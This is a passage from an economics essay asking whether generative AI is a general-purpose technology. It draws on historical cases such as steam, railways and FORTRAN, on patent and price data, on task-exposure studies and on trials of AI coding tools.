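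Their measures disagreed when used separately. Generality favoured chemicals, partly because the patent office divides what is really one large field into many classes, so citations from within chemistry look more varied than they are. (Some of chemistry's lead over electricity in Moser and Nicholas's results could have a similar cause.) Growth in patenting pointed to computing. Long delays before citation mostly picked out older, slower fields such as packaging.

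Hall and Trajtenberg then looked for patents that ranked in the top fifth of the 780 on all three of these measures: the patent's own generality, the generality of the patents that cited it, and the growth of its patent class over the next five years. They did this with five versions of the generality index, and 20 patents passed on at least one. Eighteen of the 20 concerned information and communication technology, including seven for object-oriented and windows-based software and four for internet commerce and communication. The other two of the 20 covered absorbable surgical stitches and a process useful in papermaking and sewage treatment.

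Hall and Trajtenberg call this a qualified success. But even if the three measures were unrelated, about six of the 780 patents would fall in the top fifth on all of them by chance (780 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and that is for just one of the five indexes. A shortlist of twenty therefore does not prove that a separate class of technologies exists. The better evidence is that so many of the twenty came from one field, though the growth measure favoured computing from the start. Some semiconductor companies also built up large collections of patents to protect themselves in lawsuits and to trade licences with rivals, which inflates both patent numbers and citations.

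The search can help researchers decide where to look, but it cannot identify the invention that started a trend. For example, the inventor of one of the twenty patents applied for it in 1983, probably without internet shopping in mind, and a later owner used it against companies such as Microsoft and Apple.

### Steam's small and late contribution

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2004) asked how much steam added to British productivity and when. He used growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources. Steam could contribute in two ways. Workers could have more steam power to use, which economists call capital deepening. Crafts measured this by multiplying the growth in steam horsepower per worker by the share of national income that went to the owners of steam engines. Steam power could also become cheaper to produce, which counts as a gain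 in total factor productivity.

For 1850 to 1870, horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year and the engines' income share was 1.2%, so capital deepening added about 0.06 percentage points to annual growth. Cheaper power saved resources worth 1.2% of GDP over the twenty years, or another 0.06 points a year. Together they come to 0.12. The estimates for stationary engines, which leave out railways and steamships, are as follows:

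| Period | Growth in steam horsepower per worker, % a year | Contribution to growth in output per worker, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 4.3 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 4.2 | 0.04 |
| 1850–1870 | 5.2 | 0.12 |
| 1870–1910 | 3.9 | 0.14 |

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power until around 1830, when engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. In districts with cheap coal, a horsepower of steam cost a textile mill £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines cut this to £8 by 1870, and it fell to £4 by 1910. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any. IMF (2025) also attributes the slow start to this concentration, since the sectors that used steam were too small a part of the economy for their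 gains to show. Crafts finds that, even with railways and steamships included, steam contributed little before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after Watt.

In the United States, output per worker grew 2.4 percent a year from 1996 to 2001. Information and communication technology contributed about 1.8 percentage points of that growth, counting both investment in the equipment and productivity gains in making it.

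Crafts did not estimate spillovers in his growth accounting. These are the gains that users receive without paying for them, and they are central to the idea of a general-purpose technology. But his figures for the whole economy limit how large spillovers could have been early on. British total factor productivity grew by only 0.3% a year from 1780 to 1831. Even if steam had caused all of that growth, its effect would have been modest.

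Steam may still meet the definition, since Bekar and colleagues leave growth out of theirs. Their earlier book treated steam as a minor factor in the Industrial Revolution, as Mokyr's review noted. Crafts's figures rule out only a steam-driven surge in British growth between 1760 and 1830. Ristuccia and Solomou go further and argue that steam took more than 150 years to become general-purpose, too gradual a change to cause sudden shifts in growth.

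Ristuccia and Solomou then compare electricity use per manufacturing worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan before the Second World War. Electrification was strongly linked to productivity in the United States, but not in all the other countries. Across 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, the link was moderate at best. For most of the period, though, an American factory worker used at least three times as much electricity as a European one, so the other countries may not have electrified far enough to gain as much. The result counts most against versions of the theory that predict a surge in productivity in every country that adopts the technology.

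### What it would cost to do without a technology

Robert Fogel studied the importance of American railways by asking what the country would have used instead. The method, which Fogel published in 1964, takes the quantity of a service that people actually used and compares its cost with the cost of the same quantity from the next best substitute:

social saving = (cost per unit with the substitute − cost per unit with the technology) × quantity

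For American farm products in 1890, the substitutes for railways were rivers, canals and horse-drawn wagons. Boats were slower and lost more cargo, and canals froze in winter, so merchants would have had to hold larger stocks. Fogel allowed for these costs as well as freight charges and still arrived at a social saving of a little under 3% of national product. Although railways carried an enormous share of the country's goods, he concluded that they were not indispensable, at least for farm freight.

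The social saving method has errors in both directions. It overstates the loss from not having railways because it holds the quantity of freight fixed, although farmers facing higher freight costs would have shipped less or farmed elsewhere. It misses industries that grew up only because transport was cheap, so it also understates the loss. According to Crafts, a social saving is equivalent to the total factor productivity part of growth accounting. Fogel left out capital deepening, reasoning that without railways investors would have earned a normal return elsewhere.

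Fogel's result is awkward for Bekar and colleagues, who count the railway as a general-purpose technology and also say that such technologies have no close substitutes in many or most of their uses. They could answer that a canal is not a close substitute. But that answer requires a threshold for how much worse a substitute must be before it no longer counts as close, and a social saving at least measures the difference.

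The web shop from the beginning shows how the method would separate widely used software from indispensable software. Suppose that running Postgres costs the shop $10,000 a year, that another database would cost $11,000, and that keeping reliable records without any database software would cost $100,000. Suppose also that the shop's assistant uses a language model to answer 100,000 customer questions a year at 3 cents each. A rival company's model would cost 4 cents per question, and an employee would cost $3. All these figures are invented.

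| What the shop does without | Next best substitute | Social saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Postgres | Another database | $1,000 |
| All database software | Custom record-keeping | $90,000 |
| One company's language model | A rival's model | $1,000 |
| All language models | Employees | Up to $297,000 |

A survey would count the shop as a user of both Postgres and the model, but neither saves the shop more than $1,000 a year compared with the closest alternative. If every shop were in the same position, adding more shops would raise the total saving without making Postgres or the model harder to replace.

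The last row is marked "up to" because fewer questions would be answered if each answer cost more. Few shops would pay employees to answer 100,000 questions. If this one would pay for only 10,000 at $3 each, and customers looked up the rest themselves or gave up, the loss would be between $29,700 and $297,000. The range is wide because most of the questions get answered only when answers are cheap. This will be a common problem with AI, since much of what people ask a model to do is work they would never have paid a person to do.

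A social saving also compares an economy that uses the technology with one that has long since adapted to the substitute. It leaves out the cost of a sudden change, so a regulator worried about outages would also need to know how long a switch takes.

### Two or three technologies, or 24

Economists labelled steam and electricity general-purpose technologies long after their effects were known. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg introduced the term in 1992, more than two centuries after Watt's patent and about a century after the first public power stations. Bekar and colleagues note that most people were surprised when computers and the internet became general-purpose technologies, but that people recognised the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology early on.

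Lists drawn up in hindsight are biased because they include the technologies that succeeded and omit those that looked just as promising at the same age but then stalled. They therefore can't show what fraction of the technologies that improved quickly and found varied early uses went on to transform much of the economy, which one would need to know to estimate a young technology's chances.

The lists also differ in length. Some economists recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's 2005 book names 24 across all of history, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, and includes lean production, a way of organising factories. The longer period explains part of the difference, but much of it comes from a looser standard. Putting AI on the short list with steam and electricity would be a very strong claim about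 its eventual importance, while putting it on the long list would be a weaker claim, compatible with economic effects no larger than those of lean production. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether AI is a new general-purpose technology, an extension of the information technology that has been spreading since the 1950s, part of a broader general-purpose technology based on data science, or none of these.

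## The case that generative AI is a general-purpose technology

Two teams of economists have made the fullest case that generative AI is a general-purpose technology. Calvino, Haerle and Liu made their case in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, published for the OECD in June 2025. Baily, Byrne and colleagues updated theirs in spring 2026 in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. Both teams use three criteria close to those of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg: wide use, continuing improvement, and further innovation by others.

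In the title of an earlier version of their paper, Baily and colleagues asked whether generative AI was a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb stands for an innovation that brings a temporary gain, the dynamo for a general-purpose technology, and the microscope for a method of invention, which lowers the cost of research. They think generative AI is probably both a dynamo and a microscope.

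Calvino and colleagues write only that generative AI has "considerable potential to qualify", and Baily and colleagues call their own evidence suggestive. Blockchain also had potential, so the strength of the case depends on how much generative AI has already improved and how many inventions it has already led to.

### Better models and cheaper ones

PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology* reports that Calvino and colleagues cite test scores as evidence that generative AI is improving. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 85% of the reading questions and 84% of the science questions in PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds, and did better than the average student. In mathematics it answered 40%, up from 35% for the previous model. These scores are now old, and Baily and colleagues include competition mathematics among the tasks that generative AI has since taken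 on.

A higher score doesn't by itself make anybody more productive, because developers may have achieved it by using more computing power. The computation used to train AI models grew 4.4-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Baily and colleagues therefore look for improvements that give more for the same money.

Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. This has been reported as a halving in the cost of training a model of a given size through 2024, but the study held performance fixed rather than size, which makes the result more useful here. A developer who wanted to match an existing model needed only about an eighth as much computation after two years.

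Hardware has improved more slowly but for longer. In 2007, a $349 graphics processor could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, or 0.3 teraflops. In 2024, a $299 one could do 15.1 trillion. The price of a teraflop fell from about $1,160 to about $20 over those 17 years, or 21% a year. (Baily and colleagues give 24%, which is the same fall expressed as a logarithmic rate.)

A firm that buys AI cares most about the price of running a model that is good enough for its purpose. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast that price falls. Providers charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word, so the team multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price on offer. They then fitted this equation:

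log(price of running the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

Here logit(score) is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, and c measures how fast the price changes among models with the same score. The analysis excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, since a sensible buyer would ignore it. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of advanced science and competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering is similar but is based on only 21 prices.

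Other estimates are higher. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. For other tests and performance levels, the factor ranged from 9 to 900. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, an analysis of two coding benchmarks, reports that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 on one of them and that a later model matched its score for $0.0014.

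| What gets cheaper | Cost falls each year by a factor of |
|---|---|
| A teraflop of graphics hardware | 1.3 |
| The computation to train a model to a given performance | 2.8 |
| Running a model with a given science or mathematics score | 5–10 |
| Running a model that matches GPT-4 on PhD-level science | 40 |
| Running a model with a given score on hard coding tasks | 64 |

Gundlach and colleagues attribute their figure being lower than earlier ones partly to newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such a model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer, which studies that compare only token prices miss. The data Gundlach and colleagues use also begin in 2024, after a period when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Even by their estimate, prices have fallen much faster than hardware prices.

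They also tried to estimate how much of the fall in price came from better technology rather than thinner profits. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of the hardware. They divided the price trend for these models by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year. They attribute this to better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data. The factor is close to the 2.8 for training.

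All of this concerns a fixed level of capability. Customers who always want the best model pay more each year, because the cost of running frontier models has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 annually as the models grew and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on the science questions came with higher spending. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that high running costs may not last because the price of any given capability falls so quickly, but this applies only to customers who can wait a year for the price to fall.

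Prices also fell much faster for stronger models, by a factor of 31 a year in the group with the highest science scores and 1.7 in the lowest. If the web shop's assistant costs 3 cents a question, the same answer a year later would cost about 1.8 cents at the slow rate and 0.1 cents at the fast one. The shop already saves $2.97 a question by not paying an employee $3 to answer, and either price drop would add less than 3 cents to that. Cheaper models matter to the shop mainly if they make new uses worthwhile, such as checking every product description each night or answering in forty languages.

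Generative AI therefore easily meets the improvement criterion, but so did many technologies that had little wider effect. The growth that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe depends on what users do with the improved technology.

### Products and patents

Baily and colleagues begin their list of "knock-on" innovations with ChatGPT. Before it, people could use OpenAI's models only through Python programs or a website for developers. ChatGPT's conversational interface opened them to everyone else. Specialised chatbots followed in 2023, then Google's NotebookLM, which turns a user's documents into a discussion, and "copilots" inside programming and office software.

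Most of these come from the companies that supply the models, or from their close partners, but Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criterion is about innovation in the sectors that use the technology. A chip maker that sells a good calculator has shown that its chips work, but not yet that other industries will invent things with them.

Other items on the list fit the criterion better. Robot makers can use Nvidia software to connect AI models to their machines, and newer models take in images and sensor readings and output instructions, such as how far to turn a joint. Specialised agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps) can make medical appointments, follow up on treatment and submit insurance claims. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, reads and changes files and runs tests by itself, whereas earlier assistants suggested lines of code. Anthropic is an AI supplier, but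 the programmers who use the agent work on other people's products, and a better model lets them attempt more.

Calvino and colleagues looked for the same thing in patents. They sorted generative AI patents from 2000 to 2023 by area of application, and PPC Land gives these counts for four of the more than 21 areas:

| Area | Generative AI patents, 2000–2023 |
|---|---|
| Software | 32,780 |
| Life and medical sciences | 5,994 |
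| Business solutions | 5,473 |
| Banking and finance | 1,420 |

More than 80% of generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 received at least one citation within three years, and the patents that cited them covered more fields than the originals did. Citations to patents published in 2018 came from 34 fields, including medical technology, transport and logistics.

Sometimes a patent in another field cites a generative AI patent, and a later generative AI patent then cites the patent from that other field. This looks like the feedback in the 1992 model. PPC Land reports that the number of such cases rose between 2010 and 2022. A rising share would be stronger evidence than a rising count, because the number of patents was also growing, and more patents produce more citations of every kind.

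The OECD citation analysis also provides little evidence about language models, so someone could accept all of it and still doubt that they are general-purpose. Before ChatGPT, the leading generative method was the generative adversarial network, in which one program makes images and another tries to spot the fakes. The field has since shifted towards language models. In 2025, the World Intellectual Property Organization counted 14,100 patent families (groups of applications for the same invention) for large language models and 5,200 for adversarial networks, according to its *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026).

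WIPO's count of published patent families in generative AI rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. The owners include companies far from the software business, such as the engineering firm Bosch and the Chinese electricity company State Grid. State Grid holds 1,144 families, 853 of them published in 2024 and 2025, and WIPO links them to work such as managing the grid and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. These patents are much what we would expect from an application sector innovating on top of AI.

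### How much of the patent boom is enthusiasm?

The largest owner of patent families is a reason for caution, because filing on its scale reflects what a company hopes AI will do. SoftBank, the Japanese telecommunications and investment group, has 2,985 families, almost all filed in 2023 and published in 2025. That is about a sixth of the worldwide increase between 2024 and 2025. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, says in TelecomTV's *In the quest for AI immortality, Son also rises* that he created 630 inventions in eight months, or about 2.6 a day, and had five offices working on the patents. The terms of an AI ideas contest at SoftBank also let the group file patents on the entries, though there is no evidence that the contest produced the 2023 filings.

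Patents filed in more than one country are a better sign that the owner expects to sell something, because each extra country costs money. These patents rose from 1,931 in 2023 to 3,297 in 2025, a factor of 1.7. The total grew by a factor of 2.7, so the international share fell from about 14% to 9%. WIPO points out that Chinese applicants, who account for most of the total, usually file only in China, and that many recent patents will become international later. Some of the gap will therefore close. Until then, 1.7 is the safer measure of growth, and it is still fast for two years.

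Working products are better evidence against this objection than any patent count. Programmers use coding agents, so their use doesn't have to be inferred from patent filings. Enthusiasm remains a good explanation for part of the activity in fields with many patents and few working products.

### Earlier tests on machine learning

Before ChatGPT, economists had already tested whether machine learning, the family of methods, including generative AI, in which a program learns from data, was a general-purpose technology. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis used online job advertisements to compare it with other emerging technologies. If employers in many industries advertise for people with a skill, the technology is probably spreading through those industries, and the advertisements appear long before any effect can be seen in productivity statistics. The researchers concluded that machine learning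 was likely to be a general-purpose technology.

Job advertisements have the same weakness as patents. They show what an employer wants to do, and some employers add a fashionable skill to attract applicants or impress investors. But they have one advantage over surveys, because hiring a specialist costs more than calling a technology important, as many German companies did with blockchain.

Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, tried a different check. They asked whether the answer depends on which patents one counts as AI. They took American patents from 1990 to 2019 and identified the AI patents in four ways:

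| How they identified AI patents | Patents found | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI terms in the text | 67,187 | Speeding up |
| WIPO's mix of technology codes and keywords | 158,652 | Speeding up |
| Citations to AI research | 178,004 | Slowing down |
| The US patent office's machine-learning classifier | 595,047 | Slowing down |

For each group, they measured growth, generality and complementarity. They measured generality with Hall and Trajtenberg's index, excluding citations from a patent's own class. For complementarity, they counted the different technology codes on the patents, reasoning that a patent filed under both "image analysis" and "surgery" combines the two.

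All four groups of patents had all three properties, and the smallest, from the keyword search, showed the strongest growth and generality. The result may be robust, since it held under four different methods, but those methods differed widely on what counts as AI. All four picked out only about 10,000 of the same patents, or 1.36% of the 735,565 that at least one of them picked out. Under two of the methods, AI's growth also appeared to have begun to slow.

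Hötte and colleagues also applied the same measures to other technologies proposed as general-purpose since 1990. These technologies showed similar trends, and all did better than the average patent. The measures can therefore separate promising technologies from ordinary ones, but they can't be used to predict which of the promising ones will transform the economy.

### Scoring 19,265 tasks

Patents concern inventors. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, looked at ordinary work instead. (The title is a pun on "generative pre-trained transformer", the type of model behind ChatGPT, and the economists' abbreviation for a general-purpose technology.) They took 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a database of what people do in 1,016 American occupations, and sorted them by three labels:

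- **No exposure.** A language model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
- **Direct exposure.** Someone with access to ChatGPT or a similar service could do the task in half the time or less, equally well.
- **Exposure through software.** The model alone would not halve the time, but developers could build software on top of it that would.

Human raters labelled the more general work activities behind these tasks and a subset of the tasks themselves. GPT-4 labelled every task.

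Human labelers rated 15% of tasks as directly exposed. Including tasks that needed extra software raised the share to 47%. GPT-4's labels gave 14% and 56%. At least two thirds of the exposed tasks therefore depended on software that somebody would have to write. When these software-dependent tasks were counted at half weight, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least 50% exposed.

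The jump from 15% to 47% matters most for the definition because it suggests that a language model is much more useful once other people have built software around it, and that a better model would increase the reward for building that software. This would be innovational complementarity if the software existed. The raters judged what developers could build, so the jump is a forecast by people who knew the models well.

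The labellers knew the occupations less well. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, labelled some of the activities themselves and left the rest to people who had reviewed model outputs for the company. Their method did not weight tasks by importance, and barbers came out as fairly exposed, presumably because of their paperwork. Humans and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of the labels for direct exposure, but they would agree on about 75% by chance when both call about 85% of tasks unexposed. The correlation between their labels was only 0.22, compared with 0.65 for the wider measure that includes extra software, so the larger exposure estimate, which comes from the wider measure, is the more reliable of the two.

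Exposure is also different from use. A task can be exposed because a model could save a person time on it, even if the software costs more than the time is worth, a regulator requires a human to decide, or several people would have to change their habits at once. Sometimes an older technology already does the job. For example, a language model could write an online merchant's order confirmation e-mail, one of the tasks in the database, but web shops have sent these automatically for decades. Eloundou and colleagues therefore don't predict when, or how far, firms will adopt the models.

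The forecast has come true most clearly in programming. In 2023, a tool that could take over a whole debugging task fell under "exposure through software", but by 2026 such agents were ordinary products.

### Profitable but narrow

Bresnahan, who had helped to define general-purpose technologies as a category in 1992, argued in a 2024 article, *What Innovation Paths for AI to become a GPT?*, that early commercial AI was profitable but narrow, and would need further innovation to become general. In Baily and colleagues' summary, firms had adopted this early AI mostly where they needed little complementary innovation, for example because they had been digital from the start. An online retailer that already records every click can add a system for recommending products without reorganising much, while a hospital with half its records on paper would have to reorganise substantially to use AI.

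This objection is serious because it is consistent with AI having made money. On this view, the money came from places where users had already done the inventing, which is the hard part of a general-purpose technology.

The products of 2025 and 2026 show that generative AI can no longer fairly be called narrow, which settles half of the question of whether it is a general-purpose technology. A recommendation system can only recommend, so a firm that also wants to detect fraud needs to build another system. A single language model, by contrast, can draft a contract, find a fault in a program and answer a customer, and the leading models also handle images and sound.

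Generative AI may have taken hold more in some sectors than in others. In May 2026, 31% of job advertisements in the American information sector mentioned AI skills, up from 10% in 2021. The average across all sectors was 7%. Baily and colleagues expect firms that were digital from the start to lead again, and they consider the reorganisation of other firms an open question.

### Is a language model one technology?

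Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, were more sceptical. They applied a four-part test from Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's book *Economic Transformations*, under which a general-purpose technology must be a single recognisable technology, come into wide use, have many uses and create many spillovers. They found it hard to say that language models qualify.

Rogers and Luccioni doubted that "large language model" names a single thing. Researchers do not agree on how large a model must be to qualify, or on whether a model that also handles images counts. Rogers and Luccioni's own definition would include some simple statistical models that predict a word from the few before it, if they were trained on enough text.

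Unclear boundaries are a weak reason to deny that language models are a general-purpose technology, because the same test would exclude electricity. They are a much stronger reason for caution about measurement, as the 1.36% overlap between four definitions of AI shows. The new products have made the boundaries less clear, since an agent combines a model with search, stored files and ordinary programs. Baily and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that generative AI is only the latest form of a digital revolution that began long ago.

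The objection about use is out of date. Rogers and Luccioni wrote that language models were not widely used in most of the economy, based partly on studies from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By the end of 2025, half of American workers had used AI at work at least once. They also worried that only a handful of organisations had the chips and specialists that the models require. That remains true of training the largest models, but a firm can use an existing model by paying per token, and prices have fallen quickly.

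They thought it was too early to judge spillovers, and added that ChatGPT had become popular because of its simple interface rather than any technical novelty. Baily and colleagues agree about the interface, but count it as evidence that generative AI is a general-purpose technology. The theory supports them, because a complementary innovation only has to make the underlying technology more useful. Shop assistants and office workers could not use the models until somebody built a simple interface. Many more people could then find out what the models were good for, as Bresnahan's 2012 argument about crude early products would predict.

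Outside software, it is harder to show that users then develop inventions of their own. In case studies of the information, healthcare, finance and electricity industries, Kane and Baily found companies in all four trying to cut costs with generative AI. Programmers had adopted it quickly. Elsewhere, regulation, a lack of skills and the expense of adoption often held firms back, and some attempts had so far been disappointing.

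## The case that AI is a programming tool like the compiler

Programmers have taken up generative AI faster than most other workers, and many of them regard it as one more programming tool. The best known of them is Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still has the final say over its kernel, the central part of the system. Torvalds has publicly compared AI to the compiler since at least December 2025. He roughly estimates that compilers made programming about 1,000 times faster, and that AI may make it another 10 or even 100 times faster.

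### Torvalds's argument

In a talk in May 2026, Torvalds recalled writing his first programs as numbers, the only form a processor can run. He then discovered the assembler, which translates short names for instructions into those numbers, and later the compiler. "These days, I'm figuring out AI tools are good too," he said, according to TechRadar's *'AI is a great tool, but it's a tool'*. People who boast that AI wrote 99% of their code make him angry. Compilers already wrote 100% of those people's code and nobody brags about that, as Savio summarises the point in *Torvalds on AI*.

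The web shop's programmers get the credit for its checkout page even though a compiler produced every instruction the processor runs, because they decided what the page should do. Torvalds thinks AI takes programmers another step away from the machine but still leaves that decision to them. He expects it to change programming without changing "the fundamentals".

When Torvalds calls AI a tool, he doesn't mean that it is minor. In a July 2026 e-mail to other Linux developers, reproduced in Willison (2026), he called AI "clearly a useful one" and added that this might not have been clear a year earlier. He said that developers who objected to AI in Linux could start their own version or leave. The tenfold gain he estimates would be among the largest in the history of programming, so anyone who cites him for the view that AI is an incremental tool has to account for that estimate.

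### How much the first compilers saved

When compilers were new, people measured the share of code they produced. IBM released FORTRAN, the first widely used compiler, for its 704 computer in April 1957. *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) reported that FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions at about sixty sites. The figure was notable because many programmers had doubted that the project, which John Backus led, could succeed. People lost interest in the figure as it approached 100%. The share of code that a new tool writes is thus a reasonable measure of how far the tool has spread, but it shows little about how much anyone has gained.

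The doubts had a basis in earlier systems for "automatic programming", which slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten, as Backus (1981) recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*. Their promoters had advertised "almost human abilities to understand the language and needs of the user", but the systems did clerical work, and did it awkwardly. Backus's team therefore put most of its effort into making the translated programs run about as fast as handwritten ones. Backus (1957) writes in *FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* that the team had expected to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been.

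The best cost records came from the Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs for other companies. Its cost per working instruction was about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with assembly language. Programs were about the same length in both, so the comparison is fair. The time from start to finish often fell by a factor of ten.

Ryckman's *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* reports that FORTRAN cut the effort of programming and coding at General Motors by a factor of 5 to 10, not counting the time people spent working out the problem. The cost of a typical job, including computer time and debugging, fell by a factor of only 2.5. These figures are consistent if, for example, coding had made up 70% of the cost and became seven times cheaper. Coding would then cost 10% of the old total and the other 30% would stay the same, so the job would cost 40% of what it had before, a reduction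 by a factor of 2.5.

FORTRAN also spread quickly. Within eight months it accounted for 40% of the work on General Motors' 704. A year after its release, more than half of the 26 sites surveyed were using it for most of their problems.

None of these figures is close to 1,000. However, Torvalds was starting from programs written as bare numbers, while FORTRAN's users were comparing it with assembly language, and later languages improved on FORTRAN. The comparison also breaks down for large programs. Ryckman notes that the savings soon became less meaningful because people used FORTRAN to write bigger and more complex programs than before. One was a program to prove geometry theorems, which Backus expected to reach about 16,000 machine instructions. Some users writing such programs told him the task would be "virtually impossible" if they also had to deal with machine code.

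The productivity gain can't be calculated for a program that nobody would have written by hand, because there is no earlier effort to compare with the new one. Torvalds's figure of 1,000 is best read as a claim that compilers made such programs possible. Savio compares it with the figure of 10 for AI and concludes that the compiler was a far bigger advance, but neither figure is a measurement.

### Brooks's limit on what a tool can save

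*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) reports that most observers credited high-level languages, which need a compiler or something similar, with raising productivity at least fivefold. Fred Brooks, a computer scientist who had managed large software projects at IBM, predicted that no single invention of the next decade would bring even a tenfold gain. He divided the difficulties of software into accidental ones, which come from the languages and machines of the day, and essential ones, which come from the problem itself. For a shop's programmers, remembering where a semicolon goes is an accidental difficulty, while an essential one is deciding how much to refund a customer who used a discount code on two pairs of boots and returns one.

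If a fraction *a* of the work is accidental and a tool removes all of it, the remaining work is 1 − *a*, so programmers become faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a*)

Removing half of programmers' work doubles their speed. A tenfold gain requires removing 90% of it, and a hundredfold gain 99%. Brooks thought accidental work no longer made up 90% of the total.

The same arithmetic is a problem for Torvalds. To make programmers ten times as productive at their current work, AI has to take over at least nine tenths of it. It could then leave the fundamentals alone only if they take up at most a tenth of a programmer's time, and Brooks believed they take up most of it.

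Brooks was also sceptical about AI. He thought the hard part of building software was deciding what it should do, so making that decision easier to express could bring only marginal gains. He quoted another computer scientist, David Parnas, who regarded "automatic programming" as a flattering name for programming in a higher-level language than people had at the time. Torvalds made a similar argument four decades later. Parnas's reason was that the user usually still had to specify how to solve the problem, not just what the problem was.

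That reason has become much weaker. A programmer can now describe a fault to a coding agent, and the agent will look for the cause, try a repair and run the tests. AI also helps with working out what clients want, which Brooks counted as essential. He argued that clients cannot say exactly what they want until they have tried a version of it, so he recommended building prototypes for them. Language models make prototypes quicker and easier to build. Brooks's formula still holds, but the fraction of the work that a tool can remove is larger than he expected.

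### What better programming tools add

Brooks credited the first integrated programming environments, Unix and Interlisp, with at least doubling productivity. He expected little further gain from their successors because he thought a smart editor could at most save programmers from syntax errors and simple semantic errors.

COCOMO II, a model that software managers use to estimate the cost of a project, includes a factor for the quality of a team's tools. The model estimates effort from the size of the program, then multiplies it by this factor and others. The tool factor is 1.17 for a team that has only basic means of editing, coding and debugging, and 0.78 for a team with a mature set of tools that work well together. A job that takes 100 months of labour with ordinary tools would therefore take 117 months with the poorest tools, 1.5 times the 78 months it would take with the best.

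This range covers every tool a team uses, including those for design and testing, so an IDE alone presumably adds less. The model's baseline also includes a compiler, since even the team with the poorest tools has one. FORTRAN's measured savings, by comparison, ranged from 2.5 to 10 times. An AI tool would be comparable to a good IDE if it saved a fifth of a programmer's time, and to FORTRAN if it saved three quarters.

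### Trials of AI coding tools

The first well-known trial, in 2022, tested GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as the programmer typed. Researchers from Microsoft, GitHub and MIT asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server, and those with Copilot took 56% less time. The task was short and started from an empty file, which suits such a tool. Later experiments gave Copilot to a random selection of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, and those developers completed about 26% more tasks. Both results are now out of date, because Copilot could not then run a test or work through a problem by itself.

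METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a harder test in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI than without it.

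METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones, using newer tools that included agents. METR (2026) reports the results of both trials as changes in how long a task takes. The table shows these results, and the Copilot results, converted into speeds.

| Trial | Participants | Speed with AI (1 = no change) | 
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, set task | 95 freelance programmers | 2.3 |
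| Copilot, at work | 4,867 company developers | 1.26 |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 experienced developers | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| METR, from August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

The ranges for the second trial both include 1, so these results alone do not establish any gain. But METR considers them unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason: they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

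Suppose, for example, that a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two tasks that take twenty hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no effect. Across all ten tasks, though, AI cuts the work from 56 hours to 20, which makes the developer 2.8 times as fast. METR thinks this kind of selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so the true bias is probably smaller than this.

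Agents also made tasks harder to time, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy and then could not tell how long either task had taken.

### Faster work and more valuable work

METR has also estimated the gains without a trial, in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), by examining the work that seven of its technical staff did with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. It estimated that the tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without the agent, depending on the person. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit on the real productivity gain, because they cover only the tasks that people chose to give to an agent, and because a person who finishes such tasks ten times as fast does not produce ten times as much value.

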